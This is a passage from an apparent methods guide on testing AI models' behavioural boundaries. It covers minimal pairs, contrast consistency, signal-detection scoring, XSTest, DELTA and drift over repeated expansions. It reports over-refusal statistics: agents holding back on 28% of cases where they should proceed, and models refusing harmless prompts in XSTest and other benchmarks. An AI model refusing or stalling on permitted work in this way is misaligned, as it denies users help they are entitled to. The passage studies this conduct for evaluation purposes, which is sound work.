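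Readers can label a case with a single rule in view or with the whole specification, and neither is automatically right. Another rule can properly change the answer, as a rule about respecting requests for no comments would for the tax sheet. But if one reader labels the pivot using a single rule and another labels the edited copy using the whole specification, the answers may differ for that reason alone. The same readers should label both members of a pair, with the same rule text in front of them.

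### A labelling rule

The developer can handle doubtful cases with a third label. Two people who know the seeds, at least one of them an author, separately label each case "mention", "leave alone" or "unsettled". If both give the same firm answer and can point to a seed or a reason that supports it, the case gets that label. Otherwise it is unsettled, even if one of them is confident. Models can help find doubtful cases, but a unanimous vote among them does not settle one.

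An unsettled case needs a record that somebody else can act on. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) proposes that an AI system should name the exact point of an ambiguity, give at least two readings of it, and keep track of the later claims that depend on it. The same format works for the filed-away sheet:

| | |
|---|---|
| Words in doubt | "what the user will do with the work" |
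| First reading | Only what the user plans to do now: leave alone |
| Second reading | Anything the user may do later: mention |
| Other cases affected | An archived contract with a wrong date; a backup copy of a price list |
| Ruling and reason | Waiting for the seeds' authors |

The record goes to the authors, and their answer and reason become a new seed. If they disagree and see no need for a firm line, they write that down instead. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues for treating ambiguity in alignment rules this way rather than trying to eliminate it, with enough structure for others to trace and criticise each judgement.

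Until the authors decide, the case stays out of the score. Suppose that 9 of 60 pairs contain an unsettled case and the developer guesses the labels for those cases, with even odds of being right. An assistant whose answers all match the authors' eventual rulings would be marked right on the other 51 pairs and, on average, on 4.5 of the 9, for a score of 92.5%. It would score 100% if the nine pairs were left out.

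If cases can be left out, a developer could remove awkward pairs after seeing which ones an assistant fails, so the labels should be final before any assistant takes the test. The number of unsettled pairs should appear next to the score, because these are probably the ones closest to the line. A score of 100% on 51 pairs is a weaker result if another 30 are unsettled than if only two are.

Cases that the authors deliberately left open can still catch some mistakes. Either response to the wedding speech is acceptable, but neither author wants the assistant to change 2015 to 2016 without telling the user.

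## Scoring pairs and what a score shows

Once the labels are final, the developer gives an assistant the two cases of each pair in separate conversations and grades the responses. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of individual cases with the right response. Contrast consistency counts whole pairs or contrast sets:

consistency = (number of sets with every case right) / (number of sets).

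In a set of 100 pairs of requests, the assistant should help with one request in each pair and refuse the other. An assistant that refuses everything has 50% accuracy and a consistency of zero, like the assistant that always mentions the tax rate. An assistant that tosses a coin for each request also has 50% accuracy but gets both requests right in about 25 pairs.

When a behaviour has only two possible responses, a pair can turn out in four ways. For the tax sheet and its practice-data copy, they are:

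| Sheet for the accountant | Practice-data copy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the rate | Silent | Both right |
| Mentions the rate | Mentions the rate | One right, speaks up too readily |
| Silent | Silent | One right, speaks up too rarely |
| Silent | Mentions the rate | Both wrong, the pair is reversed |

The developer should record all four counts, because consistency uses only the first.

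Larger contrast sets are harder to pass. An assistant with an independent 80% chance of getting each case right passes 64% of pairs but only 41% of four-case sets. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) generally recommends pairs in which one case has a feature and the other lacks it.

### 100 pairs at 80% accuracy

Suppose an assistant gets 160 of the 200 cases right. If its 40 errors fall in 40 different pairs, its consistency is 60%. If they fall two to a pair, only 20 pairs fail and its consistency is 80%. If the errors were independent, its consistency would be about 0.8² = 64%. In general, with *n* pairs and *a* right answers, the number of fully correct pairs *k* is at least *a* − *n* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most *a*/2.

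Johnson and Marasović's *relative consistency* compares a model with others of the same accuracy. They consider every way of spreading *a* right answers over the 2*n* cases and treat all of them as equally likely. The probability of exactly *k* fully correct pairs is then

P(*k* | *a*) = C(*n*, *k*) × C(*n* − *k*, *a* − 2*k*) × 2^(*a* − 2*k*) / C(2*n*, *a*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The first factor chooses the fully correct pairs. The second chooses the pairs with one right answer, and the power of two covers which of their two cases is right. Relative consistency adds up these probabilities from the lowest possible *k* to the model's own. It is the chance that an equally accurate model with randomly placed errors would do no better. For 160 right answers, the values are:

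| Fully correct pairs | Relative consistency |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.7% |
| 62 | 19% |
| 64 | 65% |
| 66 | 94% |
| 68 | 99.7% |

About 98% of the arrangements give between 61 and 67 correct pairs, so randomly placed errors are unlikely to produce a score of 60 or 70.

When only two responses are possible, *k* = *a* − *n* + (number of reversed pairs), so an assistant with *k* = 60 has no reversed pairs. In the other 40 pairs, the edit did not change its response. An assistant with *k* = 75 has 15 reversed pairs, which is odd. Somebody may have swapped the labels, or the assistant may be following another feature that predicts the wrong response. The developer should read those pairs before treating the high relative consistency as a good result.

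Johnson and Marasović mostly studied reading comprehension, where a question has many wrong answers and two errors in a pair often mean the model cannot handle that topic. High relative consistency is a better sign in that setting. Two models from the 2020 contrast-set study had almost the same consistency (17.3% and 17.6%) but relative consistencies of about 0% and 97.8%, because the first was right on far more individual cases.

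The calculation also assumes that all cases are equally hard, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge is unrealistic. Suppose an assistant mentions every error it should, but stays silent in only 60% of the cases that call for silence. Its accuracy is 80% and its consistency is 60%, the lowest possible at that accuracy, because all its errors are on one side of the boundary.

### A misplaced line and a blurred one

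An assistant can fail pairs because it puts the line in the wrong place or because it cannot tell the two kinds of case apart. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study perception, measures these two problems separately. Applied here, it assumes that each case gives the assistant a noisy impression of how much the error matters, and that the assistant speaks up when this impression exceeds a threshold.

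*Discriminability*, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions from the two kinds of case, in standard deviations. *Response bias*, written *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. The developer can estimate both from the hit rate *H*, the share of "mention" cases in which the assistant speaks up, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of "leave alone" cases in which it does:

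*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A *c* of zero means no bias either way, and a negative *c* means that the assistant speaks up too readily. The two assistants below have the same accuracy.

| | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 98% |
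| False-alarm rate | 20% | 38% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| *d′* | 1.68 | 2.36 |
| *c* | 0 | −0.87 |

The second assistant is better at telling the cases apart. Just moving its threshold to the midpoint would raise its accuracy to 88%, and an instruction to speak up less often might be enough to do that. The first assistant already has the best threshold for its abilities, so to improve it has to learn what distinguishes the cases, which probably takes better examples or more training.

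Errors often fall mostly on one side of the boundary. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether AI agents go ahead with an action or hold back, across 30 combinations of model and settings. The agents held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. A single agent with these rates would have a *d′* of 2.9. It would distinguish the cases fairly well but lean heavily towards caution, although the cases where agents should go ahead may also just be harder. A rule that always goes ahead scores 52.8% on this test, though it gets every "hold back" case wrong.

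### System prompts mostly move the threshold

A developer whose assistant fails one side of many pairs will probably try changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured how such changes affect refusals. They wrote 72 system prompts from eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification, with three levels of detail per priority and three wordings per level. The vaguest level only named the priority, the next gave conditions for applying it, and the most detailed also gave a default for doubtful cases.

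Ten open models responded to 850 requests, 600 of them harmful, under every prompt. Because of the cost, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro responded to only 28 to 30. A hit was a refusal of a harmful request and a false alarm was a refusal of a harmless one, so a lower *c* means more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

The table shows *partial eta squared*, the share of the variation that a factor explains once the other factors are accounted for.

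| Factor | Discriminability | Response bias |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Priority in the prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Level of detail | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering. Adding detail lowered the average *c* from 0.506 to 0.363 while *d′* stayed at about 2.4. For a model with these average values, refusals would rise from 75% to 80% of harmful requests and from 4.6% to 5.8% of harmless ones.

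The pattern held on the 28 requests that all 13 models answered. The labels are less reliable. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, classified the responses. One person checked 105 responses from the three frontier models and agreed with the final labels on 69% of them. Clarifying questions, about a third of all responses, counted as not refusing.

The prompts also set general priorities. None of them included a sentence explaining a particular boundary, such as why the tax rate matters, which a seed's author might write. Adding one could well improve discriminability, and the developer can test this by running the same pairs with and without it.

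Other settings may change more than the threshold. In 168,000 trials on factual questions with three models, Cacioli (2026, *LLMs as Signal Detectors*) found that raising the temperature changed both discriminability and bias.

### XSTest

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the most familiar test with cases on both sides of a boundary. It has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, 25 in each of ten types, and 200 unsafe prompts made by minimally editing the safe ones. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". In four of the types, which concern discrimination and privacy, each unsafe prompt corresponds to two safe ones. The test therefore contains 150 pairs and 50 sets of three, and counting it as 250 independent pairs would use 50 of the unsafe prompts twice.

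The safe prompts are needed because a model that refuses everything would score well on a test of harmful requests alone. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B until it complied with almost no harmful requests, then running XSTest to check whether it had started refusing indiscriminately. The fine-tuned model refused 3.6% of the safe prompts, fewer than the original model did.

*PsychoSafe* and *Safety for Whom?* (2026) both use only the 250 safe prompts to calculate over-refusal, the refusal of requests that the model should answer. Separate failure rates for the safe and unsafe cases are more informative than one accuracy figure, and they also limit the possible range of consistency. If an assistant fails 4% of the safe cases and 3% of the unsafe cases in a set of one-to-one pairs, it passes between 93% and 96% of the pairs.

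The original results are dated, but they illustrate both measures. This table applies the formulas to the full refusals that Röttger and colleagues reported for two open models.

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 99.5% | 38% | 2.88 | −1.14 |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 97.5% | 14% | 3.04 | −0.44 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 23.5% | 0.8% | 1.69 | 1.57 |
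| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 87.5% | 9.6% | 2.46 | 0.08 |

Removing Llama 2's prompt mostly moved its threshold, as Gupta and Tanwisuth's results would suggest. Adding a safety prompt to Mistral, which its makers had released without moderation, moved the threshold further but also raised *d′* considerably. So a prompt can improve discrimination, at least in a model with little safety training.

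Current models get nearly all of XSTest right. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists scores of 0.95 to 0.99 for six leading models of that year, and the page for Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* data, which covers 81 models, classifies the test as saturated. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026 on prompts from ten public test sets, including XSTest, and found the classic over-refusal tests close to saturated.

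XSTest is probably easy now because Röttger and colleagues wrote prompts that are either clearly safe or clearly unsafe. The prompts in a pair have similar wording but very different meanings, so a model that understands the words can tell them apart, but it may still misjudge requests nearer the boundary. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which generates new boundary questions for each evaluation, found only a weak negative rank correlation (−0.163) between models' results on those questions and on XSTest. It also found that models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.836. Much of the difference between those models may therefore come from where they set the threshold for refusing.

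### How many pairs, and what counts as one

Suppose an assistant passes all 60 pairs made from five edits to each of twelve seeds. If its true failure rate were *p* and the pairs were independent, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 4.9%, so a perfect score on 60 pairs is compatible with a failure rate of about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of pairs gives a quick approximation of this rate.

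But the 60 pairs share twelve pivots. An assistant may pass or fail all five pairs built on the tax sheet depending on whether it understands the sheet. If results for the same pivot always matched, the developer would effectively have twelve observations, and the limit would be 22%. The true limit is somewhere between 5% and 22%, and the developer can't estimate where from a test with no failures. Sixty pairs from sixty different pivots would be better evidence for about the same amount of editing, though someone would first have to write and approve the extra pivots.

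Repeated runs of the same case raise a similar problem. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test on biological research prompts, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused all 60 borderline requests and gives a 95% interval of 94% to 100% for its refusal rate. But the 60 requests were twelve prompts run five times each. With the same formula, twelve refusals out of twelve would give 76% to 100%. This wider interval is a better guide for a developer who wants to know how the model treats borderline prompts in general, because the narrower one describes only its behaviour on those twelve. Jordan ran 60 prompts ten times each and notes that precision depends mainly on the number of prompts.

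If some pairs fail, the developer can calculate an interval by *bootstrapping*. A program picks a pivot at random from the twelve, does this twelve times with repeats allowed, and recalculates the consistency using all the pairs for each pivot picked. It repeats this process several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Even if every pair were independent, 54 passes out of 60 would give an interval of about 80% to 95%.

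The best way to compare two versions of an assistant is to give them the same pairs and look only at those where their results differ. Suppose the new version passes 54 of 60 pairs and the old one passes 48. Nine pairs are passed only by the new version, and three only by the old one. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time, so the apparent improvement of ten percentage points could easily be chance.

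Repeated runs are still useful because an assistant's answers can vary. If it gets each case right 95% of the time, it gets both cases in a pair right about 90% of the time on a single run, but about 60% of the time on five runs in a row. Either scoring method is reasonable, as long as the developer chooses it before running the test. An occasional wrong answer matters more for a rule about medicine doses than for one about typos.

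Grading mistakes also lower scores more when whole pairs are scored. If a grader is right 97% of the time, an assistant that makes no errors will score about 94% on pairs. Röttger and colleagues tried a program that counted any response opening with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal. It misclassified GPT-4's helpful answer about how to dispose of a dead hamster, because the answer began by saying it was sorry to hear about the hamster. A person should read at least the failed pairs, since there will usually be few of them.

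### When a score misleads

Passing the test is limited evidence, however many pairs it contains. Röttger and colleagues describe XSTest as having "negative predictive power", meaning that failures reveal a specific weakness while a good result does not necessarily show a general strength. An assistant that passes 60 pairs about errors in spreadsheets and notes might still fail when the error is in a contract. The 5% limit applies only to edits like the ones in the test, so if every edit marks the work as practice data, the result provides very little evidence about other reasons for silence. The developer can support a broader claim by sampling pivots from the work users bring and having new people write some of the edits.

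A failure can also mislead, as Vamvas and Sennrich showed with English-to-German translation systems. They checked whether a system gave a higher probability to a correct German sentence or to an edited, incorrect one, rather than letting it translate freely. To test the method itself, they looked for the replacement of an ordinary noun with *Ding* ("thing"), an error that these systems practically never make.

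A small system trained on a larger one's output scored the *Ding* sentence higher in 5.3% of pairs built from human translations and 1.3% of pairs built from machine translations. For a second unlikely error, an overly formal use of the genitive, the rate fell from 8.8% with human translations to 0.4% with machine translations. One example shows the cause. The system scored the incorrect *Ding* version higher than the human translation, but it would have written neither. Their average log-probabilities per word or word fragment were −2.34 and −3.61, compared with −0.09 for the system's own translation.

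Vamvas and Sennrich therefore recommend building pairs from machine-generated text to predict ordinary output, though they still consider human-written pairs useful for testing how a system handles unusual input. The false alarms came from a forced choice between prepared sentences, so a developer can avoid most of the problem by letting the assistant write its own response to each case. The problem would return if the developer saved effort by comparing the probabilities of a prepared good response and a prepared bad one. The advice about realistic text also applies to pairs that include earlier conversation, because assistant turns written by a person may put the assistant in a situation it would never have created.

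Another shortcut is to describe the tax sheet and ask whether an assistant should mention the wrong rate. This tests judgement, but an assistant can judge correctly and then act differently. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tests action and judgement separately. In one version of its evaluations, an agent works on a biological task and a judge model reads the full record to see whether it declined. In the other, the agent must explicitly accept or refuse. The same split would work for the tax sheet. The full sorting task would provide the score, and the direct question would help diagnose failures.

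The direct question is especially useful when the assistant is silent about both sheets. Its threshold for speaking up may be too high, or it may not have noticed the wrong rate while sorting the rows. The signal detection figures look the same in both cases, but telling the assistant to speak up more readily would not help if it missed the error. To check, the developer can ask it afterwards, in a copy of the same conversation, to list any errors in the sheet. If the list omits the rate, the assistant probably has a problem with checking figures, and the pair has not yet tested how it decides whether to speak up.

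## Comparing the expanded set's boundary with the seeds'

Labelled pairs can test an expanded set before anyone trains an assistant on it, when faults are still easy to fix. But for any case the set doesn't include, a person or model has to infer the answer from the examples, so the answer depends partly on who or what reads them.

### Three kinds of reader

The quickest reader is a language model with the examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning a model on the examples takes longer but is closer to what will happen in use. A person can also read them, though nobody can keep 600 cases in mind. The people who wrote the seeds are poor readers of them because they remember what they meant, so a colleague who has never discussed the behaviour would be better.

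Prompted and fine-tuned models can draw different conclusions from the same data. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that models usually generalised more flexibly from data in the prompt than from fine-tuning on it. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), which used artificial languages, found that the two methods did equally well on material unlike the examples. Their biases were similar but became less so as the models learned from more examples, so the methods may differ most with a large expansion. A prompted model is good enough for a search, but the developer should check the important cases again with a fine-tuned one.

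### One list of principles, several verdicts

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much the reader matters when the text stays the same. They started with pairs of chatbot responses, each marked with the response people preferred. A model proposed principles that might explain the preferences, and a program selected up to 30 of them as a "constitution". They then used the constitution to predict preferences in new pairs.

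Clifford and colleagues call a method for turning a list of principles into a prediction an executor. One executor gives the whole list to a language model and asks which response is better. Another has a model apply each principle separately and takes a majority vote. Averaged over three datasets and six models, these two agreed on 73.4% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement between other executors ranged from 67% to 84%. Discarding weak principles and rewriting doubtful ones raised agreement between the first two from 73.4% to 78.4%.

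Models also disagreed about individual principles. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which response it favoured about 72% of the time. One model run twice agreed with itself 80.5% of the time, so more than two thirds of the disagreement between models would have appeared without changing the model.

A clear behaviour specification should produce more agreement than this, because the preferences were partly matters of taste and neither executor predicted more than about 65% of them. But in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, pairs of judge models agreed only about 70% of the time on whether a response complied with OpenAI's specification. If one model reads the seeds and another reads the expansion, many of their disagreements will therefore be unrelated to the examples.

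### The comparison, step by step

1. **Hold back some seeds.** The developer puts four of the twelve aside and expands the other eight.
2. **Set up two readers.** Both use the same model and instructions. One receives the eight seeds and the other receives the expansion.
3. **Try both on the held-back seeds.** If the seed reader fails, either the model is a poor reader or the eight seeds don't determine the answer.
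4. **Measure the noise.** The developer reruns each reader with its examples in a different order and counts how often it changes its own answer.
5. **Search for cases on which the readers disagree** more often than the noise explains.
6. **Ask the seeds' authors to decide those cases,** without telling them which reader gave which answer.

The developer has to hold back the four seeds before the expansion, because otherwise the expanded set may contain close copies of them. Step 3 can reveal a serious fault, but passing it is weak evidence. A reader that gets all four seeds right could still have a true error rate of up to 53%, by the same calculation that gave 5% for 60 pairs. Expanding three times, with a different four held back each time, tests all twelve seeds and lowers the limit to 22%. Most seeds are clear cases, so the search in step 5 matters more.

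### Query by committee

The search is a version of the method in *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992), which trains several "students" on the same labelled examples. Each student is a rule chosen at random from those that fit the examples. The algorithm then looks for a case that splits the students evenly and asks the teacher for the answer. As in binary search, either answer eliminates about half of the remaining rules.

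Unlike binary search, using a committee of student models doesn't require putting the cases in order first, because any case on which two students disagree must lie between their decision boundaries.

Seung and colleagues screened random cases until one caused a disagreement between the students, and they note that this takes longer as the students' error shrinks. If two readers differ on 10% of cases, the developer has to try about ten to find a disagreement. At 1%, it takes about a hundred, and more if most of the cases resemble the seeds.

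Editing seeds is often a faster way to build the cases. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) does something similar for causal models that fit the same data. It looks for the smallest change on which two models disagree, rather than counting how often they disagree. For the tax sheet, the developer would try the smallest edits first and stop when one makes the two readers give different answers. The developer then sends the edited sheet to the authors, and if their answer differs from the one for the original, the two sheets form a minimal pair.

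In Seung's query by committee, the students all learn from the same examples, so they can disagree only on cases those examples leave open. Here the seed reader and the expansion reader learn from different examples, so they may also disagree because one set contradicts the other.

### DELTA

A language model can write cases aimed at the difference between two rules. Dong and colleagues use one this way in DELTA, their measure of ambiguity in policies, published in October 2026. They repeatedly give GPT-5 two policies from the same field and ask for varied cases that, if possible, comply with one and violate the other. Policies in one field usually have similar aims, so the model has to use the finer differences between them.

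Raters then judge every case under every policy. Each answers two questions: does the policy permit this, and does it prohibit this? The answers can conflict. A rule against using AI for homework doesn't prohibit a student from quizzing herself with AI, but a rater may feel that it doesn't permit it either. With *q* = 1 for "permits" and *q′* = 1 for "prohibits", the rater's verdict is

(*q* + 1 − *q′*) / 2,

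which is 0.5 for someone who answers no to both. If *x* is the mean verdict of all raters on a case, the disagreement on that case is

*d* = 4*x*(1 − *x*).

*d* is 0 when everyone gives the same firm answer and 1 when the raters are evenly split. If 24 of 30 raters firmly say the policy permits the case and the other six firmly say it prohibits the case, *x* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.64. The policy's DELTA score is the average of *d* over all cases.

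The score also splits into two parts, one for raters who are undecided and one for raters who disagree with each other. If all 30 raters have a verdict of 0.5, *d* is 1 even though they all gave the same answers.

The raters can be people, but Dong and colleagues mostly simulate them. GPT-5 generates opposed pairs of fictional people, such as a university administrator and a student activist. A model writes a paragraph on each person's values and concerns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash then judges the cases as that person.

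To check the simulated raters, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 policies on campus speech, ranging from a ban on inciting imminent lawless action to "The university affirms its commitment to truth." They paired the policies with 20 real controversies and recruited 30 Americans per policy, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents. Each person judged all 20 controversies under two policies. The simulated and human scores ranked the policies in a similar order (rank correlation 0.48). Scores from asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was matched the human scores much less closely.

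The correlation of 0.48 is moderate and comes from a single subject. With only 20 policies, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.76. More importantly for anyone reusing the method, people wrote the policies and the cases came from real life, so the check tested the simulated raters but not the case generator. Nobody has yet shown that asking for cases between two policies finds the ones people dispute.

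In a second test, Dong and colleagues generated ten vaguely worded policies on which the raters should agree and ten precise-sounding ones on which they should disagree. DELTA separated the two groups perfectly, while direct ratings by a model ranked the policies in nearly the reverse order. Dong and colleagues acknowledge designing this test to expose the weakness of direct ratings. DELTA scores are relative, so a developer can compare two versions of a rule only if the cases and raters stay the same.

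The case generator is easy to adapt. A model summarises the seeds as one rule and the expansion as another, then writes cases where the two rules disagree. Suppose the summaries are "mention errors that affect what the user will do" and "mention wrong numbers and ignore misspellings". The model might write a bank transfer with a misspelt payee, or a wrong page number in notes that the user is throwing away. The summaries are used only to find cases, and the readers still judge each case from the full sets because a one-line rule leaves a lot out.

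### What a disagreement means

Suppose the developer runs four seed readers and four expansion readers, each with its examples in a different order. Let *x*ₛ be the share of seed readers who answer "mention" and *x*ₑ the share of expansion readers. DELTA's formula then splits into disagreement within the two groups and disagreement between them:

4*x*(1 − *x*) = ½[4*x*ₛ(1 − *x*ₛ) + 4*x*ₑ(1 − *x*ₑ)] + (*x*ₛ − *x*ₑ)².

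| Seed readers answering "mention" | Expansion readers answering "mention" | Total | Between groups | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 | 1 | The expansion contradicts the seeds |
| 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | The expansion settles something the seeds left open |
| 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | The expansion is inconsistent with itself, or has no similar cases |
| 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 | 0 | Both sets leave the case open |

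The total is the same in the first and last rows, and both scores are the same in the middle two, so the developer needs the counts as well.

Each result calls for a different repair. If the expansion contradicts a seed, the contradicting labels are wrong, and the developer should regenerate that part. If the expansion settles a case the seeds left open, its label may be correct, but the authors have to rule on it, as with any other unsettled case. If the expansion contradicts itself, a search for its most similar cases will usually find near-copies with opposite labels, and the authors' ruling on those cases shows which labels to change.

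The table can mislead if there are too few seed readers. *Activized Learning* (2011) defines the *region of disagreement* as the cases on which at least two rules that fit the examples disagree. Outside that region, the examples determine the answer if one of those rules is the true one. Four runs of one model represent very few of the rules that fit twelve seeds, so all four may give the same answer to a case whose answer the seeds don't determine. This is another reason to ask the authors.

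### An invented example: 196 good cases and 12 failed pairs

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer expands the twelve seeds into 600 cases, and reviewers approve 196 of 200 chosen at random. That is 98%, with a 95% interval of about 95% to 99%.

The developer also has 60 minimal pairs, 15 for each of four facts, labelled by the people who wrote the seeds. A model reads the expansion and answers both cases in each pair. It gets both cases right in 48 pairs, so contrast consistency is 80%.

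| Fact that differs within the pair | Pairs right, of 15 |
|---|---|
| Whether anyone will rely on a wrong figure | 15 |
| Whether the user will delete the part with the wrong figure | 14 |
| Whether the user already knows about the wrong figure | 14 |
| Whether a misspelling will affect what the user does | 5 |

The 80% doesn't describe any of these rows well. The reader is right on 96% of the pairs about wrong figures and 33% of those about misspellings. If the 12 failures had fallen at random, the chance of ten or more landing on the same fact would be less than 1 in 100,000.

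The developer first reads the ten failed pairs. In every one, the reader stays silent in both cases, even when a misspelt client name is about to go out on an invoice.

Next, the developer checks whether the errors come from the model or the expansion by giving the same model only the twelve seeds. It gets 6 of the 15 misspelling pairs right, and 13 when the authors' reasons are attached to the seeds. The model can therefore handle these cases, but the seeds don't make the right answers clear without the reasons, which the generator never saw.

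Finally, the developer searches the expansion for misspellings that matter. It contains 11, and nine of them are labelled "leave alone". A random sample of 200 should include about three of those nine, and three of the four cases the reviewers rejected were of this kind. Nobody noticed the pattern, because three bad cases in 200 looked like ordinary mistakes.

Correcting nine labels would leave only 11 examples of this kind among 600, so the developer instead gives the generator the authors' reasons, adds two of the failed pairs to the seeds, and regenerates the set. Those two pairs can no longer serve as a test, so two new ones replace them. The developer then reruns all 60.

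| Fact that differs within the pair | First expansion | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on a wrong figure | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Deletion of the wrong figure | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| User's knowledge of the wrong figure | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Effect of a misspelling | 5 | 14 | 14 |
| All 60 pairs | 48 | 53 | 57 |

The second expansion fixes the misspellings, but the reader now also mentions wrong figures in columns that the user is about to delete. Many of the new cases are documents about to go out, and the assistant mentions an error in nearly all of them. A developer who reran only the 15 misspelling pairs, or looked only at the total, which rose from 48 to 53, would have missed the new fault. The third expansion includes more cases with deleted columns and repairs the fault.

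### Describing the edits that change an answer

A person can read ten failed pairs, but not the thousands of edits an automatic search may produce. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to summarise such results in plain language. The system adds, removes or replaces one concept in a prompt, and an automatic grader checks whether the target model's output now meets a chosen goal. The summarising model then describes which kinds of edit work and which do not, and revises its description using the edits that the description misclassified.

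One goal was to make maths problems harder. The description for GPT-5 lists adding an irrelevant variable or an exponent as edits that work, and only changing a value as one that does not. Adding irrelevant variables had little effect on o4-mini or two Gemini 2.5 models. Kalibhat and colleagues then used the descriptions to choose new edits, which reached the goal 1.86 times as often, on average, as edits chosen without the descriptions.

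A developer could produce one description for the seed reader and one for the expansion reader. In the invented example, the expansion reader's description would probably include "replace the wrong number with a misspelling" as an edit that leads to silence. If the seed reader has the authors' reasons, its description should not include that edit. A plausible description can be wrong, so the developer should check how well it predicts the reader's answers to new edits before relying on it. The 1.86 figure shows that the descriptions were useful for choosing edits, but it does not show that they were complete.

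### Drift over repeated rounds

The second and third expansions in the example both started from the approved seeds. If each new set were instead built from the last one and checked only for agreement with it, small shifts in the boundary could add up.

Suppose the developer's line is at 0.42 on the importance scale, each round moves it up by 0.03, and the check detects only shifts larger than 0.05. Every round passes, but after five rounds the line has moved by 0.15, to 0.57. If each shift were randomly up or down, the line would typically end up only about 0.07 from where it started.

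The shifts that language models introduce may well be systematic. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of models and found that some properties moved towards particular values, toxicity more strongly than length. A bias too small to notice in one output can grow along the chain. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that repeated translation also distorted news articles, and that longer chains tended to distort them more.

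Coarse tests can miss a shift in the boundary. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) had a model rephrase clinical notes five times, each time from the previous version. Predictions of whether a patient would be readmitted stayed about as good, while the assignment of detailed diagnostic codes got steadily worse. A specification's boundary also depends on details, so reviewers could keep approving 98% of random cases while it moves.

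Drug trials have the same problem, known as *biocreep*. McDonnell, Rex and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks*, describe a chain of trials in which drug B seems no worse than A, C no worse than B, and D no worse than C. Each drug may be slightly less effective than the one before, so D can end up worse than A. They propose comparing every new drug with the same high-quality standard. *A victim of its own progress*, on migraine trials, recommends also considering the reference drug's original placebo trials.

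The fixed standard for an expansion is the original seeds plus the pairs and rulings their authors have approved. The twelve seeds are not enough by themselves. In the earlier threshold example, any line between 0.2 and 0.8 gave the right answer on every seed, so a line that had drifted to 0.57 would still pass. The authors may change their minds, but they should then replace the seed openly and record why, so that the standard changes only when somebody decides to change it.

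### When both readers are wrong

The comparison finds only disagreements, so it misses mistakes that both readers make. Using the same model for both readers keeps differences between models from affecting the comparison, but it also makes shared mistakes more likely.

Adding other models helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better and compared their mistakes. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much independent evidence as

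*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

separate judges. For ten judges based on five small open models, the correlation was 0.21 and the result about 3.5. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their correlation was 0.56, so the three counted as about 1.4. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found much the same with nine models judging whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. They all agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions, and were right on only 90.9% of those. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagreed about many of these questions too, so some of the "mistakes" are debatable.

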